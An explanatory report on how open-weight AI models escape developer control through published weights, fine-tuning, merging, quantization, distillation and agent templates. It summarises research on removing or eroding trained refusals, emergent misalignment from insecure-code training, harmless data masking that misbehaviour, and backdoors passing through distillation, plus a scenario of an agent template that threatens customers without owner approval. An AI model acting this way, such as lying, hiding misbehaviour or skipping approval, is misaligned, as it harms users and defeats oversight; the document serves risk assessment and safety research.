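# Open-weight models and the loss of single-developer control over AI development

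## What is handed over when model weights are published

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every fragment of text that could come next. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers slightly to improve the model's predictions. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The resulting weights are stored in files that cost almost nothing to copy.

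Many companies never release their weight files. In centralised deployment, the provider keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests to those servers and get answers back. Anthropic deploys its Claude models this way.

Anyone who has the files can change them, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a ministry might fine-tune one on a minority language. A variant is any model made by changing or combining published weights, and a base model is the published model from which a family of variants descends. People mostly find and exchange models through hosting platforms, which store models, rank them and offer them for download. The main one is Hugging Face.

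People can also change what a model does without changing its weights. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running code or sending messages. An agent template is a copyable package of instructions, memory, tools and settings that turns a model into an agent. Two people who use the same weights with different templates can get agents that behave very differently.

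### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source", usually incorrectly. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reserves the term for a model with open weights and code, adequately documented training data, and a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. Meta releases its Llama models with code for running them but not for training them, and under a restrictive licence. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. However, a Swiss public consortium has published the weights, data and training code of a national model.

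The weights matter most for a risk assessment because, with them alone, anyone can retrain a model, remove parts of its behaviour or combine it with another model. A typical open-weight release provides little of the information needed to understand the model. Without the data and training code, outsiders can't rebuild it from scratch and have a harder time finding out why it behaves as it does.

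### The controls that end

A provider has certain controls for as long as it keeps a model's weights to itself. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describe much the same set.

| Control | In centralised deployment | After publication |
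|---|---|---|
| Access | The provider checks who its customers are and bans abusers | Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model |
| Filters | Separate programs on the provider's servers block harmful requests and answers | Users can switch the filters off or never install them |
| Monitoring | The provider can watch traffic for signs of misuse | Use on private machines is invisible to the developer |
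| Updates | One fix reaches every user | The developer can offer a fix, and each holder decides whether to take it |
| Withdrawal | The provider can stop serving the model | Existing copies keep working |

Two OpenAI models illustrate the last two rows. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, and OpenAI cannot do the same for those copies, as Casper and colleagues point out. Governments also lose the ability to have a model withdrawn by ordering a single provider to do it. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 withdrawn this way, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable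 5 ban*.

Closed models can have variants too. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the provider's own interface, and OpenAI has offered this for GPT-5. Those variants stay on the provider's servers, under all five controls, whereas publishing the weights lets others make variants that the provider cannot control.

A few restraints come with the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and copies of a model keep this training, but the refusals are weak protection. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on cyberattack tasks, safeguards barely hindered the work. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, so the testers tried again a few times. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals out. Licences are a weak restraint too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese military users adopted Meta's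 models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

The largest open-weight models need machines that few people own, so many users rent hardware from cloud companies, which can refuse customers. Miller and colleagues write that no outside organisation can limit or oversee the use of a downloaded model unless the user chooses to run it on somebody else's infrastructure. That exception gives an assessor little reassurance about models small enough to run at home or in an office.

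The losses in the table are much of what attracts users to open-weight models. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to anyone. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later because the provider can't update or withdraw the model in the meantime. AISI counts this stability among the benefits of open weights, along with some kinds of safety research that require access to a model's internals.

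### Why nobody can undo it

The handover happens when the developer publishes the weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, began offering its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on 4 November (Raschka 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). During those twelve days, Moonshot could have fixed a flaw for every user at once or cancelled the release.

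Once model weights are published, anyone can copy them exactly, and a copy of a copy works as well as the original. The model runs without contacting the developer, so the developer can't disable it remotely. Anyone who has a copy can pass it on, so the developer doesn't know who has one.

Hosting platforms can still delete a model from their own pages. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for many casual bad actors, who won't look far for a copy, but no barrier for a motivated one once others have stored or rehosted the files. Pirate Face, whose front page is titled *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, lists open models as torrents, which users download from one another's computers rather than from a central server. Its operators advertise links "that can never be taken down". A torrent does become unavailable if all the people sharing it stop, but a developer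 who regrets a release would have to persuade all of them to do so.

Releasing a model's weights is irreversible in the sense that the developer can't make people stop using the model. Most models still fall out of use when something better comes along.

### Many selectors, none in charge

Publishing a model's weights also hands over the choice of which version the public gets. In centralised deployment, the provider makes that choice. After publication, it is shared among many selectors, people whose choices affect which variants or templates others copy, use or build upon. An engineer picks the cheapest variant that passes the company's tests. A hobbyist combines two popular variants and uploads the result. The staff of a hosting platform decide how to rank models, and thousands of people download the highest-ranked ones.

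Each selector judges by what they can see and care about, such as speed, price or a willingness to answer. None of them chooses the overall mix, and none can reverse it. Over many rounds of copying and changing, the traits that selectors reward should become more common, while traits nobody checks can drift. The worry is that the selectors' combined choices determine which variants persist, and may favour unsafe behaviour that no one asked for. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, calls selection that arises from an open environment an "ecosystem" scenario, as opposed to a "breeder" scenario in which people set the criteria and control reproduction.

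Public discussion mostly concerns a different worry, that a criminal will use a capable model to do harm. This worry is well founded. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with dangerous uses, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Casper and colleagues add that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

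Misuse requires bad intent and only a single copy of a model, while uncontrolled selection can happen without bad intent and depends on how popular a variant is. A variant that helps with poisons and has forty downloads matters a great deal for misuse but hardly at all for selection. Roughly the reverse is true of a slightly careless variant that ten thousand businesses have built into their products. No criminal would seek it out, but its flaws are widespread and later variants may descend from it. Well-meaning users can produce such a variant by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change.

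The two worries overlap in practice. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face's *Models* page included Qwen3.8-27B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7.52 million downloads. A variant from an independent uploader, with "Heretic-Uncensored" in its name, was a few places lower with 1.73 million. "Uncensored" means that someone has deliberately removed the model's trained refusals. Some of the variant's downloads surely came from people with bad plans and others presumably from people who were tired of being refused, but the download count doesn't show how many came from each group.

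### How many models, and how capable

Selectors have many models to choose from. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said Hugging Face had more than 3 million models and 18 million users when he announced that Nvidia would buy the platform (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). By late October, Hugging Face's own page showed a count of 3,192,960 models. Developers have built over 170,000 variants on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the platform's autumn survey.

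Most of the three million uploaded models are little used. According to an earlier Hugging Face survey described in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads over their whole lifetime, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in capability by about three months. Raschka calculated this using an index that puts models from different years on one scale, counting back for each open-weight model to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out, but a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone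 publishes a better open-weight model.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, estimates it at six to seven months in October 2026. Earlier that year, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

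The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put it at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, which may explain part of the difference. All of these comparisons use closed models that the public can buy, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release. "About three months" is therefore towards the short end of the plausible range, and the cybersecurity figure is a better guide for an assessor worried about hacking.

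AISI treats the gap as the time that defenders with access to the best closed models have to fix their systems before similar abilities may circulate without safeguards. The gap also matters for uncontrolled selection, because it determines how close to the frontier a new family of variants can start.

### Model M and the assessor's task

Suppose that a company publishes Model M, a mid-sized model with 30 billion weights. According to Miller and colleagues, models with 7 to 70 billion weights can probably run on a single graphics processor or a small cluster, so a small firm or a determined hobbyist could use M without asking a cloud company. The company has trained M to refuse dangerous requests, and supplies it with a separate filter program and a licence that forbids harmful use.

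A year later, hosting platforms list about 400 variants whose makers name M as the base model. Some are specialised for law or medicine, some are compressed to run on cheaper machines, and some are uncensored. The count excludes agent templates written for M, and nobody knows how many more variants are on private machines. The developer has since published an improved M, but many of the 400 are still based on the old one.

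An assessor now has to judge how much risk this family poses and what anyone can do about it. The first step is to establish how variants and templates arise, since that determines what a descendant of M can inherit or lose. The assessor then needs to find out which ones spread and who chooses them before deciding whether people still control the selection. The assessor must also define unsafe behaviour before testing for it, and the test has to cover the worst variant that others could make from M, not only the version the developer published. Even if the result is bad, judging whether publication was a mistake requires a comparison with centralised deployment, including the marginal risk, which is the risk that M adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The last step is to choose what to do, which cannot include recalling M.

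## How a model variant is made and what it inherits

Some makers of Model M's 400 known variants retrained it, some attached a small file of extra weights, and others only compressed it to run on a cheaper machine. The method affects which of M's properties a variant keeps, including its trained refusals and any undiscovered flaws.

Hugging Face keeps a partial record of which model descends from which. Tags on a model's page can link it to a parent and mark it as a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantization. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees from the records of 1.86 million models. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 had 147 members over five generations. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies descended directly from IBM's own model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their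 own, and the other 128 variants all came from them. A change made by the uploader of either one could have reached much of the family.

### Five methods and their costs

Full fine-tuning starts from a copy of all the weights and can change every one. The maker supplies examples, usually requests paired with good answers, and a training program adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to them. This takes a lot of memory because the machine has to hold each weight along with several numbers that guide its adjustment. A common recipe needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 480 gigabytes (GB) for M's 30 billion weights. That would fill six data-centre processors with 80 GB each, leaving no room for the training examples, so the maker would probably rent a server with eight. The largest open-weight models need far more memory. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight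 AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, expect that only well-resourced groups can fine-tune those models.

Many makers avoid most of this cost by training an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when loaded with it. The usual kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is one of these matrices, the adapted model uses

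W' = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Multiplying B by A gives a matrix of the same size as W, so the program can add the two together. The narrow dimension that B and A share is the adapter's rank.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-16 adapter for that matrix, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% of the original number. Using fewer weights makes the adapter less flexible, since every row of BA is a mixture of the same sixteen rows. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in practice the maker also multiplies BA by a constant that controls how strongly the adapter acts.

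Training an adapter for a small model takes only one processor. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, after compressing the models to 4 bits per weight. Compressed this way, M would take up about 15 GB, which leaves working room even on the smaller, 40 GB version of the chip. Users can unload an adapter to get the original model back. The maker can also add BA to W permanently and upload the result, which looks much like the product of full fine-tuning.

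Merging requires no training at all. The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models' weights:

W_merged = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the first model's share. If a weight is 0.20 in a medical variant of M and 0.60 in a legal one, an equal merge sets it to 0.40, and the program does the same for the other 30 billion weights. An ordinary computer with enough storage can do this, though slowly. The two models must have matrices of the same sizes, and merges work best when the models share an ancestor, because weights in the same position then tend to have similar functions. Another popular method, task arithmetic, subtracts the base model from each variant and adds the differences back to the base in chosen amounts. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) covers both methods.

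Quantization stores the weights at lower precision. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest available value. At 4 bits, M shrinks from 60 GB to about 15 GB and fits on a good home graphics card. The copy keeps everything in the model, with small rounding errors. Most people who can run a model can also quantize it, which may be why quantized copies made up most of Granite's direct descendants.

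In distillation, the maker collects a "teacher" model's outputs and trains a "student" model on them, without copying any of the teacher's weights. In the simplest form, the student learns from finished answers, so the maker only needs to be able to send the teacher questions, and the teacher can be a closed model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compares this with a richer form in which the student is also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next fragment of text. The maker pays to generate the answers and to fine-tune the student. Distillation is not one of the four relationships that Laufer and colleagues could trace, so their family trees connect a student to the model whose weights it started from but leave out its teacher.

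### Harmless training can weaken refusals

People can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals on purpose, and well-meaning makers of variants also weaken them by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues were among the first to show this accidental weakening, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They took two models that almost always refused dangerous requests and fine-tuned them on popular sets of everyday instructions, using each set once. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions from eleven categories. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that received the worst grade.

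| Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat (open-weight) | Alpaca, general instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly, general instructions | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct, questions about images | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

The damage was worse when training changed the weights in larger or noisier steps. Mixing 250 examples of safe refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, still well above the original 5.5%. Adding more examples, up to 1,000, made little further difference.

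These models are old, but the result has held up on newer ones. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, after removing any questions related to safety, and tested them with 440 unsafe requests. They repeated each training run five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. In every case, the fine-tuned models fulfilled substantially more of the unsafe requests than the originals. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama variant fulfilled 73% of the requests and another, which differed only in its seed, fulfilled 82%. An assessor who has tested one variant of M therefore can't assume that another made with the same recipe is equally safe.

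The same team had Llama answer the training questions and then trained it on its own answers. Harmfulness rose much less, which suggests that the damage comes mainly from unfamiliar content or style in the data and only slightly from the training process. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises other explanations, including evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer and on a small share of the weights. If so, training for an unrelated purpose could easily disturb its effects.

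Models that take in sound have the same weakness. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers used a filter to pick the recordings, so a maker choosing data for ordinary reasons would probably do less damage.

### Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour

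Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that was never in the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the answers contained security holes that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. According to Dubiński, Betley and colleagues' *Conditional misalignment* (2026), it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), puts the rate of harmful behaviour on unrelated questions at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1.

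Betley's team also trained a model on nearly identical code but reworded the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security course. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. The implied intent therefore seems to matter, since the code alone can't explain the effect.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), fine-tuning strengthens a "persona" that the model already contains. The researchers found a small set of patterns in the model's internal activity that were common to bad training data from four unrelated fields. When they blocked these patterns during fine-tuning, the rate of broad misbehaviour fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added the patterns to a model without fine-tuning, it misbehaved in up to 45.4% of cases. If this explanation is right, every variant of M inherits the potential for such behaviour, and the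 maker's fine-tuning data determines whether it appears.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI follow-up, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues later showed that harmless data can hide such misbehaviour without removing it. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversation. Even with 90% insecure code in the mixture, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on just 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% and 31.2% of the time, respectively. When the researchers instead trained models on insecure code first and harmless conversation afterwards, even 10,000 harmless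 examples left some misbehaviour that a code-related cue could bring out. The mixing experiment gave similar results with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model.

This matters for lineages because a later maker can unknowingly hide an earlier maker's mistake. Suppose a software firm fine-tunes M on its own code archive, which contains many security holes, and uploads the variant. Someone else trains that variant on polite conversation and publishes it as a general assistant. The assistant might pass the usual tests and still misbehave for customers who use it to write code.

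#### How often open-weight models are affected

Open-weight models differ enormously in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained adapters for eight of them on thirteen datasets that cause the effect. They then asked 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions from the same field as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

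Δ = (r' − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r' is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5, meaning that the model moved half of the way to the worst possible rate.

Ministral-3-14B had the highest average, 0.565, followed by Llama-3.3-70B with 0.306. Four other models were close to 0.2, Gemma-4-31B was at 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B was at 0.001. When the researchers trained the models on the same requests with good answers, scores barely increased, so the bad answers caused the increase. Part of Ministral's score may be due to a general decline in ability, since it also lost almost seven percentage points on ability tests.

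The result for Qwen3.8-27B looks encouraging because the Alibaba model is widely downloaded and was on Hugging Face's trending list in October, but full fine-tuning might affect it more than the adapters did. The model has an unusual design, and the adapters changed the attention weights, which relate the words of a text to one another, in only 16 of its 64 layers. Each result also comes from a single training run.

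*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) is more reassuring overall. It reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, and finds that larger models are more susceptible. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, but their largest model had only 70 billion weights. The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining disagreement, because a test with a few broad questions can miss some changes. On the eight general questions from the original research, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on insecure code scored zero on average, although discrimination had increased by 0.18.

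*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models usually learned the intended task before they began to misbehave, so stopping the training early avoided the misbehavior in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Makers can only use this finding if they check the model during training, which many hobbyists presumably don't do.

### What survives merging and quantization

Merging can dilute a model's safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), researchers averaged the assistant versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B each with its own raw version from before assistant training, in proportions from 10% to 90%. As the raw model's share grew, scores for avoiding toxic language fell until they were about level with the raw model's, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly moved, staying between 60% and 62% for Qwen. Training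 that causes emergent misalignment can also change behaviour without much loss of ability. Averaged over the thirteen datasets that Domingues and colleagues used, six of their eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original scores on tests of ability.

The paper argues that such a merge can't be less safe than the raw model, which the public already has. That is plausible when a model is merged with its own earlier version, but it doesn't cover a merge of two variants from different makers. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that neither parent had, and that nobody can test for all of it.

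There is less research on whether a merge passes on bad behaviour that a parent picked up in fine-tuning. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* looked at emergent misalignment and other abilities that appear outside the training task. Merging methods designed to stop the parents' changes from interfering with one another did the most damage to both trained and unplanned abilities, and they damaged the unplanned ones somewhat more. Merging may therefore weaken emergent misalignment, but a maker can't rely on it to remove bad behaviour, since it also weakens the skills that made the parent worth merging.

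Quantization has less predictable effects on refusals. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that it generally makes models less safe and worse at following instructions, but can also make them refuse more, and that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves their behaviour well. Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which 2-bit compression increased vulnerability more than 4-bit or 8-bit did. Some quantization methods include a little fine-tuning to repair the damage from rounding. *Q-resafe* (2025) tests these methods separately from those without fine-tuning, and varies the training data, because a maker who fine-tunes while compressing takes on the risks of both processes. A safety result for the full-size M is a reasonable first guess for a 4-bit copy, but someone still has to test the copy.

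All these methods can also pass on flaws in the base model. Tse and colleagues point out that when many applications depend on a few base models, one flaw can make the applications fail in similar ways at the same time. If M has a bias that its developer overlooked, most of the 400 variants probably have it too.

### Traits can pass through unrelated data

Distillation can give a student more than the skills its maker wanted. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with open-weight models. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of random-looking three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student started from the same model as the teacher but was not given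 the instruction. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

In one such experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B with a rank-32 adapter raised the share of its answers containing "wolf" from 8.9% to 50.4%. But the effect was fragile. The students had trained with Qwen's standard opening instructions, and when the researchers left these out of the test, the figure was only 12.9%. The best rank varied by animal, ranks that were too low or too high gave weak results, and full fine-tuning produced no effect. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of adapters.

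That conclusion now seems too strong. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) also reports the effect under full fine-tuning, although in Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding but reports no transfer in a Ministral model. Yet a Ministral model was the most susceptible to emergent misalignment in tests by Domingues and colleagues, so resistance to one of these problems may be a poor predictor of resistance to the other.

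*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that traits also passed from teacher to student through solutions to school maths problems and through Python code, as well as through numbers. The student often picked up a trait related to the teacher's. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could increase the student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 75.3% of the paper's comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. An assessor who checks only for the teacher's known trait could therefore miss what the student learned.

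Traits more serious than a favourite colour can transfer in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of skills and of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In one experiment, the researchers trained a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters in words, had it answer ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those answers. That copy's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points. A control model trained on the original model's answers didn't improve.

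The same experiment failed when the student came from another model family. Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers and 9.8% without that training, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers directly taught it to count letters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) likewise describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

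This condition makes subliminal learning a risk in popular open-weight families such as M's, where all variants share a base. If the maker of a flawed variant publishes maths solutions that the variant wrote, another maker may use them to train a second variant. The second variant could then acquire the flaw, and checking the solutions for harmful content wouldn't reveal the problem. Data from an unrelated model would carry less of this risk. It is unknown whether such transfers happen often outside laboratories, and the effect's dependence on settings suggests that many would fail.

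An assessor who has the student's weights may not need the training data to identify inherited traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identified them from the student's adapter alone, by comparing it with directions in the base model that correspond to particular words. This method presumably works best for traits that a single word can describe.

### Costs, inheritance and evidence by method

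The costs below are for Model M, which has 30 billion weights. The last column assumes that the maker has uploaded the variant, because an assessor cannot see a private copy.

| Method | Cost and who can do it | What persists | What an assessor can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | About 480 GB of processor memory; a firm or anyone who rents a large server | Most knowledge and the base model's flaws; refusals often weaken, and narrow bad data can cause broad misbehaviour | All the weights and how they differ from M's; the training data only if the maker publishes it |
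| Adapter | One data-centre processor; a small firm or a determined hobbyist | M's own weights stay the same; while loaded, the adapter brings the same risks as full fine-tuning | The exact change, and M's behaviour with and without it, unless the maker has added it to the weights permanently |
| Merging | An ordinary computer with enough storage; almost anyone | A blend of the parents' traits; knowledge seems to last better than restraint | The weights; the parents and their proportions only if the maker names them |
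| Quantization | An ordinary computer or a single processor; almost anyone | Nearly everything, with small errors; refusals can weaken or strengthen | Differences between the answers of the copy and the original to the same questions |
| Distillation | The cost of the teacher's answers plus fine-tuning; anyone who can fine-tune the student | The student's own inheritance, the behaviour it copies and sometimes hidden traits, chiefly when both models share a base | The student's weights and behaviour; often neither the teacher nor the data |

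## How agent templates spread behaviour without new weights

Agent templates can spread new behaviour without changing the weights the developer published, whereas fine-tuning, merging and the other methods all produce new weight files.

### What a template contains

An agent template is usually a folder of text files with some settings. The table describes an invented one, written for Model M, that sets up an agent to chase unpaid invoices for small businesses.

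| Part | What it does | In the invoice template |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before every task | Find overdue invoices and write to the customers |
| Persona file | Describes a character, tone and beliefs | Polite but persistent |
| Memory | Keeps notes from one session to the next | Which customers have paid late before |
| Tools | Let the agent act through other programs | Email and the accounting software |
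| Skills | Explain how to do a particular job, sometimes with scripts | How to match payments to invoices |
| Permissions | Limit what the agent can do alone | Ask the owner before sending an email |

The software that runs the agent puts the instructions, persona and relevant notes into the model's input along with the task. If the model's answer includes a request to use a tool and the permissions allow it, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. This repeats until the task is finished. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) explains that loading a skill also adds its text to the model's input.

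A copied template may not give an agent the same abilities on every machine. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) points out that identical skill text can have different effects because the host software determines which tools are available and where they can run.

### Why templates are cheap to copy and change

A template with 2,000 words of instructions takes up about 12 kilobytes, roughly a five-millionth of M's 60 GB. Anyone who can use a text editor can change it and see what they have changed. Addy Osmani, who co-chairs a conference on AI programming, told the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly that "almost nobody I work with is tinkering with weights". The same people constantly rewrite skills, memory files and the other material around the model.

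Templates are also easier than adapters to move between models. An adapter works only with the base model its maker trained it on. *Heirloom* (2026), a method for moving a phone user's personal adapter to a new base model, has to train a new adapter to imitate the old one's answers. A template is mostly ordinary language, so any sufficiently capable model can use it.

*MacAgentBench* (2026) compared OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, with a basic setup on desktop tasks. On tasks covered by OpenClaw's skills, the success rate of the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 55.9% with the basic setup to 89.4% with OpenClaw, and that of the open-weight Qwen3VL-32B rose from 28.7% to 52.9%. On tasks without a matching skill, Qwen did slightly worse with OpenClaw than with the basic setup, so the skills probably account for most of its gain.

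Moving a template can still go wrong. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing a new model on the old memory and completely rebuilding the indexes the agent uses to search it. Changes to the host software can also break a template. A redesign of OpenClaw made many existing skills fail, and a partly broken skill could return wrong results without an error message.

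### From one upload to thousands of users

Suppose a bookkeeper uploads the invoice template to a public registry. An accountant copies it, changes the business name and installs it for twenty clients. One client finds the approval step tedious, deletes it and uploads the result as a faster version. A consultant adds another author's negotiation skill, with instructions to mention legal action after the second reminder. A software company then puts the consultant's version in a free starter pack, and 5,000 firms install it.

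Those firms now have an agent that threatens their customers with legal action without asking anyone. Nobody involved planned this, and M's weights haven't changed. An assessor could test M and all 400 of its known variants without finding the problem.

A firm can also keep the template after replacing M. When a better model comes out, the firm can enter the new model's name in the settings and leave everything else as it was. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied how developers of open-source applications responded when providers retired the models those applications used. Only 8% of the code changes it examined also modified the prompts, and 4.5% mentioned an evaluation. Instructions written for one model are therefore often reused with the next, unchanged and with little sign of testing.

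Some providers move templates to new models for their users. ChatGPT users can make "custom GPTs", which are packages of instructions and settings. OpenAI automatically moves custom GPTs based on a retired model to its closest successor, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

A provider can still cut off a template that depends on its servers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some of the remaining users had formed attachments to characters they had developed with it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on attempts to recreate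 the model. PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026) described users advising one another on moving their companions to other models, most often Claude.

Those who moved to Claude came to depend on another provider. With an open-weight model, they could have kept both the character and the model on their own machines. Firms that run the invoice agent on their own copies of M can likewise keep both.

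### OpenClaw and its skill marketplace

OpenClaw went viral in early 2026, and so did ClawHub, the public registry where people share skills for it. Xiong and Zhang counted 33,399 skills on 20 March, 65,175 on 22 June and 68,096 on 14 July. Growth peaked in March and April, and 63% of the skills listed in June dated from those two months.

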